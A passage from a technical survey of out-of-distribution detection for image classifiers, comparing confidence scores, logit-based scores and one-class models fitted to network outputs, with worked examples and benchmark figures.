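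Both rules treat the corners as the most normal outputs, whatever the network returns for normal inputs. Suppose a network classifies pictures that people disagree about and returns something like (0.6, 0.4, 0) for most of them. A confident output would then be unusual, but neither rule could reject it. Detectors fitted to the whole output vector could, because they learn the region of normal outputs from examples.

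### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed two changes to the baseline and called the result ODIN. They divide the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$S_i(x;T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

They also adjust the image slightly in the direction that raises its own top probability, where $\hat y$ is the predicted class:

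$$\tilde x = x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(-\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\big)$$

The detector then computes the top class probability for the adjusted image. The adjustment needs no label, and it tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images.

Liang and colleagues used temperatures as high as 1,000. At that level the exponentials are nearly straight lines, and for $K$ classes the top probability is approximately

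$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{z_{\max}-\bar z}{T}\right),$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. So the ranking now depends on how far the largest logit stands above the average. The logits (5, 0, 0) give a top probability of 0.987 at $T=1$, and (6, 2, −10) give 0.982, so the baseline ranks the first input as more normal. At a high temperature the order reverses, because the largest logit is 3.3 above the average in the first case and 6.7 above it in the second. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) credits ODIN's success to this return from probabilities to logits. (With two classes, temperature alone can't change the ranking.)

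For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped pictures from TinyImageNet, another set of object photographs, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. That result is now mainly of historical interest. Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each OOD data set, using 1,000 images from it, so they tuned the detector on examples of what it was supposed to detect, although they reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant. Zhang and colleagues tune on classes that don't appear in the test, and they dropped the resized TinyImageNet and scene pictures from that period because obvious artefacts made them trivial to detect. In their benchmark, ODIN does worse than the plain baseline on CIFAR-10.

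### What normalisation discards

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the logits (10, 0, 0) and (1, −9, −9) give the same point on the triangle, about (0.9999, 0.00005, 0.00005). No score computed from these probabilities can separate the two cases. ODIN's temperature doesn't help either, since the largest logit is 6.7 above the average in both.

The maximum logit does separate them, at 10 and 1. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed it as a baseline for networks with many classes, where normalisation causes another problem. A clear photograph of a husky may have high logits for several similar breeds, which then share the probability. With logits of (10, 10, 0), the top probability is only 0.5, but the maximum logit is still 10. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo,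 Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the other large logits are also informative. Adding them reduced FPR95 on ImageNet-1K by 6.73% compared with the maximum logit alone.

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combines all the logits:

$$E(x) = -T\log\sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

Liu and colleagues in effect recommend $T=1$, since their score needs no tuning, and their detector accepts inputs with low energy. The energy is minus the log-sum-exp of the logits. The log-sum-exp is about 10 for logits (10, 0, 0) and about 1 for (1, −9, −9), although both give the same softmax probabilities. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but log-sum-exp values of 11.19 and 7.11.

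The three scores are closely related:

$$\log\sum_k e^{z_k} = z_{\max} - \log \max_k p_k$$

When two inputs have the same largest logit, energy ranks the less confident output as more normal. It gives 10.69 for (10, 10, 0) and 10.00 for (10, 0, 0). A detector with a maximum-logit threshold of 5 accepts any input with at least one logit of 5 or more, and the energy rule accepts a similar region with rounded edges. Both accept (10, 10, 10), which lies at the centre of the probability triangle, where the output is least confident. Neither region can be drawn on the triangle, because each point there represents a whole line of logit vectors that differ only by a constant added to every logit.

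The energy score lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average FPR95 over six OOD data sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on the house-number and texture data sets.

Liu and colleagues justify the score by arguing that low energy corresponds to a high density of the input. This is hardly a guarantee, because the usual training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax.

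Adding 9 to every logit for some images but not others leaves the loss unchanged but changes which images have low energy. So if energy separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, it does so because of how trained networks happen to behave. *TriScore* (2026) identifies a related flaw, that some classes have larger logits than others on all normal inputs, regardless of the evidence in a particular image. It subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

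### High confidence far from the data

The accepted regions for the maximum logit and energy have no upper limit, so they include extreme values, just as the straight line accepted an apple far larger than any real one. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the largest probability has a similar problem.

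It concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Since there are finitely many regions and each is convex, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one and never leaves. From then on each logit has the form

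$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k\cdot x + a_k.$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the logit of the class with the largest slope $v_k\cdot x$ exceeds the others by a widening gap, and the probability of that class tends to 1. If the slopes are 0.3 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog" and the constants are equal, the gap at $\alpha=50$ is 10, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99995. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical weights within a region, a condition that trained networks almost always meet. A fixed temperature only delays the effect. The maximum logit and energy scores fail in fewer directions, because they accept the distant input only if at least one logit grows and reject it if all the slopes are negative.

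This overconfidence comes from the architecture. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on training examples, return nearly equal class probabilities far from the data.

Hein and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, which cannot be arbitrarily far away because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Their experiments suggest that the problem occurs with images too. They scaled up random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1 for CIFAR-10, then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. On each of four data sets, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had a top probability above 0.95. They also searched near noise images for the images on which the network was most confident. The CIFAR-10 network's top probability on these averaged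 1.000, compared with 0.949 on real test images, and the AUROC was 0.035.

### Why the scores still work on photographs

Someone has to construct such images, though, and the scores do much better on ordinary photographs. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note that softmax confidence reaches an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99 on common tests, and that methods designed to capture this kind of uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. They offer two explanations.

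The layout of the last layer affects how well confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Training tends to spread the weight vectors of the classes evenly, at 120 degrees to each other for three classes, which leaves a large region between them where the network is uncertain. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three handwritten digits, with these vectors either frozen in various arrangements or learned, and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Every network classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only the evenly spread arrangement and the learned one gave a high AUROC for telling digits from clothing.

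A deep network's features respond to patterns that distinguish the known classes, and an unfamiliar image rarely contains those patterns in the usual combination. The image's feature vector therefore tends to be shorter or to point in an unusual direction. Ignoring the last layer's bias terms, halving the length of the feature vector halves every logit, which has the same effect as doubling the softmax temperature. For example, logits of (4, 0, 0) become (2, 0, 0), and the top probability falls from 0.96 to 0.79.

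This reply explains why the scores often work, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work on a particular image. In tests by Pearce and colleagues, most failures came from unfamiliar images whose features overlapped with those of the training data, and extrapolation far from the data mattered less.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found that unfamiliar images produced unusually high values in some features of a large network trained on ImageNet-1K, which inflated the logits. This pattern fits the filter account less well. They cap every feature at the 90th percentile of feature values on normal images. Because features can't be negative, the cap also limits how large any logit can get. Capping reduced the average FPR95 of the energy score from 58.4% to 31.4%, though classification accuracy falls by about one percentage point if the developer also uses the capped features to classify.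 On CIFAR-10 it helped much less, reducing FPR95 from 35.6% to 32.9%.

### Standing on current benchmarks

Wang and Xiao (2026) ran 18 detectors on the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The table gives AUROC for some of them, with ODIN's results taken from Zhang and colleagues. GEN is a generalised form of entropy, and LogitGap uses the gap between the largest logit and the others. The last two rows, included for comparison, are CADRef, which uses features relative to each class, and Scale, which rescales the features before the last layer.

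| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| GEN | 0.882 | 0.914 | 0.769 | 0.898 |
| LogitGap | 0.887 | 0.919 | 0.767 | 0.897 |
| CADRef | 0.890 | 0.915 | 0.796 | 0.963 |
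| Scale | 0.826 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.965 |

The logit scores clearly beat the largest probability only on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. On near-OOD images, the largest probability, the 2016 baseline, is about as good as energy. Over eight tasks, the largest probability has an average rank of 11.3, energy 10.6 and the maximum logit 10, while GEN and LogitGap do better at 7.4 and 6.9. CADRef has the best average rank, 4, among the detectors that Wang and Xiao ran on every task.

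Energy can also do worse than the largest probability at a fixed threshold. Wang and Xiao define FPR95 as the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images, which reverses the usual definition. For near-OOD images on CIFAR-10, this share is 48% with the largest probability and 61% with energy. For far-OOD images on ImageNet-1K, energy does better, with 38% compared to 51% for the largest probability.

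Some of the low near-OOD scores on ImageNet-1K come from SSB-hard, which contains many pictures of known classes. On the hand-checked NINCO images, the largest probability has an AUROC of 0.80 and Scale has 0.85, so a gap remains when the labels are clean.

Park and colleagues tested whether keeping the length of the feature vector, which sets the scale of the logits, helps detection. On CIFAR-10, dividing each feature vector by its length raised the AUROC of the largest probability from 0.898 to 0.920. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, the same step reduced the AUROC of energy from 0.875 to 0.649. Dividing by only part of the length worked well on both, but the best amount differed between data sets. Their detector, which measures how sharply the log-sum-exp curves as the features change, averaged 0.872 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.844 for the largest probability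 and 0.854 for energy.

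## Learning which output distributions are expected

Confidence scores fix the shape of the accepted region in advance, but a developer can also learn that shape from the network's outputs. As with features, the developer runs the trained network on normal images, collects the output distributions and fits a one-class model to them. The detector then rejects a new input if the network's output for it is unlike the collected ones.

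The images should come from data held back from training, because a network tends to be more confident on its own training images than on new ones. They don't need labels, since the model describes what the network outputs for normal images and the network's mistakes on them count as expected outputs too.

### Two outputs with the same top probability

Suppose a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and trucks often confuses cats with dogs, but hardly ever confuses either with trucks. On normal photographs, outputs like (0.50, 0.48, 0.02), in the order cat, dog, truck, are then common, while outputs like (0.50, 0.02, 0.48) almost never occur. Both outputs have the same top probability and the same entropy, because they contain the same three numbers in a different order. Any score that treats the classes as interchangeable therefore gives both outputs the same value.

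KL matching can. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, the paper that introduced the maximum logit. They started from the observation that networks tend to be confident about some classes and unsure about others, so the same output can be normal for one class and odd for another. The method groups held-out images by the class the network predicts and averages the outputs in each group. The average for class $k$ is that class's template, $d_k$. The score of a new output $p$ is its distance from the nearest template, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

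$$\min_k D(p\,\|\,d_k), \qquad D(p\,\|\,d)=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{d_j}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when $p$ gives substantial probability to a class that has almost none under the template.

Suppose the templates are (0.60, 0.38, 0.02) for cats, (0.38, 0.60, 0.02) for dogs and (0.02, 0.02, 0.96) for trucks. The divergences are then as follows.

| Output (cat, dog, truck) | From cat template | From dog template | From truck template | Score |
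|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.06 | 0.02 |
| (0.50, 0.02, 0.48) | 1.38 | 1.59 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Any threshold between 0.02 and 1.28 accepts the first output and rejects the second. The second output's divergence from the cat template is high because of its probability for "truck", which alone adds 0.48 × log(0.48/0.02), or 1.53. The other two terms are slightly negative.

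KL matching can also reject an output for being too confident, which thresholding the largest probability never does. The output (1, 0, 0) has a divergence of 0.51 from the cat template. If the network's outputs for real cats are never that confident, this is a good reason to suspect that the input is out-of-distribution.

But a template is an average, and few outputs may be near it. Suppose about one in five "cat" outputs were (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), from clear photographs, and the rest were (0.51, 0.47, 0.02), from ambiguous ones. The cat template would be the same, but a clear photograph would score about 0.44, more than twenty times as much as an ambiguous one, although both are ordinary.

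### How well KL matching works

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on one network trained on ImageNet-1K and another trained on Places365, a collection of scenes. The unfamiliar inputs included noise, computer-generated blobs, textures and scenes.

| Average AUROC | Largest probability | Maximum logit | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 0.852 | 0.872 | 0.887 |
| Places365 | 0.760 | 0.858 | 0.858 |

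KL matching's lead over the maximum logit on ImageNet-1K comes from the blobs, where it scored 0.99 and the maximum logit 0.79. On the three sets of real photographs, the maximum logit averaged 0.82 and KL matching 0.81. But KL matching had higher precision, the share of rejected images that are unfamiliar. Averaged over thresholds, its precision on ImageNet-1K was 60%, compared with 46% for the maximum logit. Hendrycks and colleagues still preferred the maximum logit because it performs similarly and needs no extra data.

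Later results for KL matching vary with the normal data. On ImageNet-1K, the figures in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* give it an AUROC of 0.766 for near-OOD images and 0.876 for far-OOD ones. Wang and Xiao's figures for the largest probability on the same test sets were 0.760 and 0.852, so learning the templates helped a little. It hurt on two smaller datasets in *ExCeL* (Karunanayake, Seneviratne and Chawla, 2023), which reports an overall AUROC of 0.764 for KL matching on CIFAR-100, against 0.790 for the largest probability, and 0.847 against 0.867 on ImageNet-200. The gap in FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was much wider, at 75% against 57%. Averaging may be part of the reason, because FPR95 depends on the least typical normal inputs and a single template per class is likely to fit those badly.

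Another drawback is that the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of classes, as *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) points out. With 1,000 classes, each image needs 1,000 comparisons of 1,000 numbers, or one million terms, which is manageable, but 30,000 classes would require 900 million terms per image.

The version in pytorch-ood, a widely available software library, avoids most of this. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.klmatching* shows that it compares an output only with the template of the predicted class, which is arguably a better test and takes less computation. In the example above, the network predicts "cat" for the strange output, but the nearest template is the one for trucks. The library's rule would compare the output with the cat template and give it 1.38 instead of 1.28. The library also builds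 its templates from the images' true labels, although its documentation describes a method that needs no labels.

### Isolating unusual outputs

An Isolation Forest uses no templates and instead measures how easily random cuts separate one point from the others. Suppose five values of the probability for "truck" are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.48. A cut placed at random between the smallest and the largest has a 94% chance of landing between 0.04 and 0.48, which isolates 0.48 immediately. Isolating 0.02 takes at least two cuts, one on each side.

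With whole output vectors, each tree picks a class at random before every cut and keeps cutting until its points are isolated or it reaches a maximum depth. The forest averages the number of cuts for each output over many trees, and a small average marks an outlier. When the forest is trained only on normal outputs, a new output follows the existing cuts. An output with an extreme value ends up beside the most extreme normal outputs, on the branches that stop soonest.

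Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, turned this into a detector with three steps:

1. Run the trained network on a validation set, which most developers already have.
2. Fit an Isolation Forest to the resulting softmax outputs.
3. Apply the forest to the output for each new input.

The network stays as it is, so its accuracy doesn't change. The detector uses only the network's outputs, not the image or the features, so this is one of the purest tests of one-class classification on outputs.

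Diers and Pigorsch used eight image data sets. Five served as normal data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Cars196 (196 models of car), a set of cat and dog photographs, and a set of cassava leaf photographs. They fine-tuned an EfficientNet, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, on each of these five. For each normal set, the other four served as foreign data, along with textures and house numbers, which gave 30 comparisons. They kept the eighth set, the food pictures of Food101, for a supervised version of the detector.

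The table shows the AUROC of three detectors that all use the same softmax outputs. The last column is the supervised version.

| Normal data | Classes | Network's error | Largest probability | Isolation Forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 2 | 1% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Cassava leaves | 5 | 14% | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
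| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 15% | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Cars196 | 196 | 34% | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Average | | | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

On average, the forest ranked images no better than the largest probability did. Its FPR95 was somewhat worse, at 56% against 51%.

### A misleading error rate

Diers and Pigorsch put more weight on another measure, the OOD error, because a system in use has to make a yes-or-no decision. Their figures are consistent with this being the share of all test images that the detector wrongly labels as normal or foreign. The forest seems to do better on this measure, with an average of 0.26 against 0.30 for the largest probability.

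We can conclude little about the forest from that lead, because the two detectors used different kinds of threshold. For the largest probability, Diers and Pigorsch set the threshold so that 95% of normal images would pass. For the forest, they seem to have kept the software's default threshold, which was far too lenient for some networks and too strict for others.

With CIFAR-100 or Cars196 as the normal data, the forest accepted every image in all 12 comparisons. This follows from its error rates. For example, when the test set contained 10,000 normal CIFAR-100 images and 8,041 foreign pictures of cars, the error was 0.4457, which is the foreign share of the test set (8,041 out of 18,041). With cars as normal and house numbers as foreign, the forest accepted every house number despite an AUROC of 0.92. For cats and dogs, however, the figures imply that the default cut-off rejected about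 20% of the normal photographs.

The forest's lower average error comes entirely from the cassava leaves, where its error was 0.22, against 0.57 for the largest probability. Without them, the averages are 0.27 for the forest and 0.23 for the largest probability. A developer can easily fix this problem by setting the forest's threshold from normal data, as with any other score, but it makes AUROC and FPR95 the right figures to compare.

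### Why the forest failed on CIFAR-100 and did better on cars

The forest's AUROC was well below that of the largest probability on CIFAR-100 (0.71 against 0.86) and well above it on Cars196 (0.78 against 0.66). Most of this reversal comes from the largest probability, whose AUROC was 0.20 lower on Cars196 than on CIFAR-100, while the forest's was only 0.07 higher.

The top probability does badly on cars because the network is unsure about them. The network gets a third of the test images wrong, and to accept 95% of normal cars, the detector has to accept images with a top probability as low as 0.077, compared with 0.213 for CIFAR-100. If real cars get such diffuse outputs, a low top probability is only weak evidence that an image shows something else. Diers and Pigorsch similarly argue that existing methods have little information to use when a data set is hard to classify, and that using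 the whole output then helps.

But accuracy can't be the full explanation. The networks for cassava leaves and CIFAR-100 have almost the same error, 14% and 15%, yet the forest matched the largest probability on one and did much worse on the other.

The number of classes probably matters too. By default, each tree in this software learns from 256 randomly chosen examples, which is about 26 per class for CIFAR-10 but only two or three for CIFAR-100 and one or two for Cars196. With so few examples per class, a normal output has almost no neighbours of its own class in the tree, so isolating it may take about as few cuts as isolating an abnormal one. If so, the forest is mediocre on both CIFAR-100 and Cars196, and it wins on Cars196 only because the alternative is worse.

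The experiment can't confirm this, because the five data sets differ in subject, accuracy and number of classes. A better test would keep the images fixed and merge some of the classes, as Long and colleagues did with dog breeds. It would also vary the number of examples per tree, since Diers and Pigorsch didn't tune the forest.

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* reports that an Isolation Forest fitted to features from the last hidden layer did worse than chance on two datasets of photographs that can each show several objects. Its AUROC was 0.46 and 0.41, against 0.91 and 0.90 for the maximum logit. The forest was fitted to these features rather than to softmax outputs, so the result doesn't refute Diers and Pigorsch's idea, but it suggests that Isolation Forests are a poor default for data with many dimensions.

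### Known classes and label smoothing

The forest's lead on CIFAR-10 (0.92 against 0.89) also comes largely from two of the six foreign sets, the photographs of cats and dogs and the pictures of cars. CIFAR-10 has classes for cats, dogs and automobiles, so these images are in-distribution by the rule about unseen labels. The detectors differed most on the cars, where the AUROC was 0.94 for the forest and 0.70 for the largest probability. Without these two sets, the forest averages 0.96 and the largest probability 0.95.

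The training method may also have favoured the forest. Diers and Pigorsch used label smoothing, which teaches the network to be less than certain. With ten classes and their setting of 0.2, the target for a cat is 0.82 for "cat" and 0.02 for each of the other nine classes, instead of 1 and nine zeros. Normal outputs should therefore gather around a pattern with a moderate peak and an even remainder. An image that gets 0.82 for one class and 0.18 for a single other class has the same top probability but breaks this pattern. Ordinary training pushes the top probability towards 1 and the others towards 0, which leaves much less of a remainder to learn from. It is an open question whether the forest would do as well with ordinary training.

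### Showing the detector outputs for food

The supervised version replaces the forest with gradient boosting, which builds a classifier from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Diers and Pigorsch trained the classifier to distinguish the network's outputs on its validation images from its outputs on the food pictures in Food101, then tested it on images that contained no food.

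This detector had an average OOD error of 0.14, an AUROC of 0.92 and an FPR95 of 25%, all much better than the forest's. But it is no longer a one-class classifier, because it is trained on examples of what it should reject. It learns where the outputs for food lie, and relies on the outputs for other unfamiliar images being similar.

Diers and Pigorsch support that assumption with a two-dimensional plot of the CIFAR-10 network's outputs. The known classes form separate clusters, with the food pictures between them, and house numbers land in much the same places as food. (They caution that such plots don't preserve the overall layout of the data.)

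How much the food pictures helped varied a lot. On Cars196, gradient boosting's AUROC rose to 0.99, so the network's outputs for cars and for other things differ consistently, in a way that neither the forest nor the largest probability detected. Over the other four networks, gradient boosting averaged 0.91 and the largest probability 0.90. Gradient boosting was worse than the largest probability at telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 ones, with 0.70 against 0.84, so what it learned from the food pictures didn't always generalize. Still, using those pictures to train the network itself, a method called outlier exposure, gave an average AUROC of only 0.86.

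### Distances and rankings

Other detectors, such as the early method OpenMax, keep the one-class approach but describe normal outputs differently. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, class OpenMax among the methods based on extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. OpenMax fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extremes, to each class and uses it to adjust the network's output activations. It assigns some of the total activation to an additional "unknown" class, and rejects an input if that class scores highest or if no class exceeds a threshold. In Karunanayake and colleagues' tests, OpenMax was slightly worse than the largest probability, with an overall AUROC of 0.780 against 0.790 on CIFAR-100 and 0.852 against 0.867 on ImageNet-200.

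Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *Igeood*, compare outputs using the Fisher–Rao distance, which measures the length of the shortest path between two probability distributions:

$$d(p,q)=2\arccos\Big(\sum_k\sqrt{p_k\,q_k}\Big)$$

The distance is 0 for identical outputs and $\pi$ for outputs with no class in common. Each class's central output is the one with the smallest average distance to the outputs for that class's training images. With the earlier templates as centres, the common output (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) is 0.20 from the nearest centre and the strange output (0.50, 0.02, 0.48) is 1.29 away. The distance to the nearest centre therefore works much like KL matching.

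But Gomes and colleagues chose the sum of the distances to all the centres as their score, because it did slightly better in their tests. Their detector accepts inputs with a large sum. In the example, the sum is 2.90 for the common output and 4.53 for the strange one, so the strange one would get the better score. With ten classes and centres near the corners, a completely certain output has a sum of about 28.3 and a uniform one about 25.0. The sum therefore mostly measures confidence, even though it uses centres learned from normal data.

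That may be why it performed so much like the fixed scores. Its AUROC, averaged over six combinations of network and normal data, was 0.857 when the detector could use only the outputs, compared with 0.848 for the largest probability and 0.852 for energy. Gomes and colleagues also tuned the detectors on a separate set of outliers.

ExCeL, proposed by Karunanayake and colleagues, uses the order of the lower probabilities and ignores their sizes. In CIFAR-100, when a network correctly labels a picture "elephant", "bear" often comes second, third or fourth. For chairs and tables, "bed" is often in the top five. For each predicted class, the method records how often each class takes each rank, using correctly classified training images.

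It then converts these frequencies into rewards and penalties. With 100 classes, each class would take a given rank about 1% of the time by chance. A class that takes the rank at least 5% of the time receives a reward of 0.101, and one that never takes it receives a penalty of the same size, with smaller values in between. "Bear" comes second to "elephant" about 8% of the time, so an image whose top two classes are "elephant" and "bear", in that order, receives the full reward for the second rank. The rank score is the sum of these values over all ranks, and the final score is 0.8 times the rank score plus 0.2 times the maximum logit.

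The table compares ExCeL with the maximum logit alone, which isolates what the order of the classes contributes.

| Normal data and test | AUROC, maximum logit | AUROC, ExCeL | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ExCeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.811 | 0.807 | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.797 | 0.820 | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.829 | 0.824 | 59.8% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.911 | 0.920 | 34.0% | 28.5% |

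The cat-dog-truck pattern does exist in real networks, and it helps detect images that are very different from the training data. It hardly helps with near-OOD images, and AUROC even falls slightly. Karunanayake and colleagues explain that similar objects produce similar rankings. If an unfamiliar animal looks enough like an elephant for the network to choose "elephant", then "bear" is a likely second choice, as it is for real elephants. The researchers chose ExCeL's weights and cut-offs on a validation set, which in this benchmark includes images from held-out unfamiliar classes, so ExCeL isn't strictly a one-class method either.

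### Probabilities or logits

The choice of coordinates also matters when fitting a model to output vectors. Suppose two outputs give "truck" probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.01. On a scale from 0 to 1, these are almost the same point, and a random cut would separate them about 1% of the time. As logits, measured relative to a class on which the two outputs agree, they differ by 4.6, which could be a large gap. An Isolation Forest could therefore accept an output expressed as probabilities but reject the same output expressed as logits. KL matching is in between because it uses the logarithm of each probability ratio but weights it by the probability.

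Logits also keep the overall level that softmax discards. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes a nearest-neighbour search over whole logit vectors. In its example, a network trained on handwritten digits labels a picture of clothing a "2". The picture's logit for "2" is fairly typical of a real 2, but its logits for "0" and "8" are unusual, so its logit vector lies away from those of real 2s. A detector using only the maximum logit would miss this difference because it would use only the logit for "2".

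## Stating what the unfamiliar inputs look like

A developer who fits a detector only to normal data still assumes something about the inputs it should reject. Zhang and Wischik, as well as Li and colleagues, argue that detection compares two distributions. Rejecting an input is a mistake if it is rare in the training source but even rarer everywhere else. If they are right, the developer should state what the unfamiliar inputs look like, because the detector will rely on some assumption about them anyway.

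### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a share $\pi$ of the inputs in use come from an OOD source with density $p(x\mid\text{OOD})$, and the rest come from the training source with density $p(x)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given input is OOD is

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{\pi\,p(x\mid\text{OOD})+(1-\pi)\,p(x)}.$$

The probability that it is ID has the same denominator, with $(1-\pi)\,p(x)$ on top. Dividing one by the other gives the odds:

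$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

The first factor is the same for every input, so only the likelihood ratio affects how a detector should rank them, but the first factor does affect the choice of threshold. In the earlier example with two bell curves, a photograph with a brightness of 3 had a ratio of about 12. The probability that it comes from the brighter source is 92% if half of all photographs do, and 11% if only 1% do.

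A change of coordinates doesn't affect the ratio, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor.

The ratio rule also catches the most OOD inputs for a given false-alarm rate. Rejecting a small region causes false alarms in proportion to $p(x)$ and catches OOD inputs in proportion to $p(x\mid\text{OOD})$, so the ratio measures how many OOD inputs are caught per false alarm. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and Zhang and Wischik note that it also makes the ratio the best possible score for AUROC.

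### A right and a wrong alternative

Suppose familiar data follow $N(0,1)$ and we allow 5% false alarms. A detector that rejects low-density inputs rejects every value with $|x|>1.96$. If the developer states that unfamiliar data follow $N(2,1)$, the likelihood ratio is $e^{2x-2}$, which increases with $x$, so the best detector rejects only values above 1.645.

| Rule | False alarms | Caught from $N(2,1)$ | Caught from $N(-2,1)$ |
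|---|---|---|---|
| Low density, $\lvert x\rvert>1.96$ | 5% | 52% | 52% |
| Ratio, $x>1.645$ | 5% | 64% | 0.01% |

Assuming the correct alternative raises the detection rate by 12 percentage points because none of the detector's false alarms come from very negative values. But if the unfamiliar data follow $N(-2,1)$ instead, the same rule detects about one in 7,500.

A developer who is unsure of the direction can specify an equal mixture of the two. The ratio is then proportional to $e^{2x}+e^{-2x}$, which grows with distance from zero on both sides, so the best rule is again $|x|>1.96$. The low-density rule is therefore also a ratio rule when the developer expects unfamiliar inputs to be equally likely on either side.

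### Proxies for the other distribution

Bishop's 1994 work on reliability in industry, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, proposed treating novelty detection as a choice between two distributions, one for normal data and one for unknown data. It tested the method on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Bishop used a constant for the unknown distribution, which makes the ratio of the two densities proportional to the density of the normal data.

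Zhang and Wischik call any such stand-in for the unknown distribution a proxy and show that several later methods differ mainly in which proxy they use. Ren and colleagues fit a second generative model to altered training images that keep the background but lose the object. If background and object are independent, and both models describe the background equally well, the background cancels in the ratio of the two models' likelihoods. Another method uses a model limited to small patches of an image, assuming that familiar and unfamiliar images share their fine detail.

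Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor as their proxy. An image that compresses to $L(x)$ bits gets a probability proportional to $2^{-L(x)}$, so the score for normality becomes $\log_2 p(x)+L(x)$. This could correct the failure on house numbers, where a model trained on CIFAR-10 gave them about 3,300 bits more log-density than CIFAR-10 test images. House numbers would score lower than the CIFAR-10 photographs if their compressed files were smaller by more than 3,300 bits (about 410 bytes).

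Even a detector that thresholds the entropy $H$ of a classifier's output has a proxy, proportional to $e^{H}p(x)$. With ten classes, $e^H$ ranges from 1 to 10, so this proxy is the training source with ambiguous images made up to ten times as common. It never produces anything the training source doesn't, so it is a poor description of unfamiliar inputs such as aeroplanes shown to a network that classifies pets.

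That example also shows a weakness of the framework. Almost any score can be written as a likelihood ratio by working backwards to the proxy that would justify it, so having a proxy is no evidence that a detector works. The framework does make explicit what a detector assumes unfamiliar inputs look like. Zhang and Wischik leave open how to find a proxy that separates the normal data from many different sources at once.

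### Real pictures instead of noise

A developer doesn't need a formula for either density, because a classifier can learn their ratio from examples of both sources. It can learn a level set from samples of a reference measure in the same way. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) see little reason to expect a classifier trained against uniform noise to help with photographs of other things, and suggest using a large, varied collection of real images instead.

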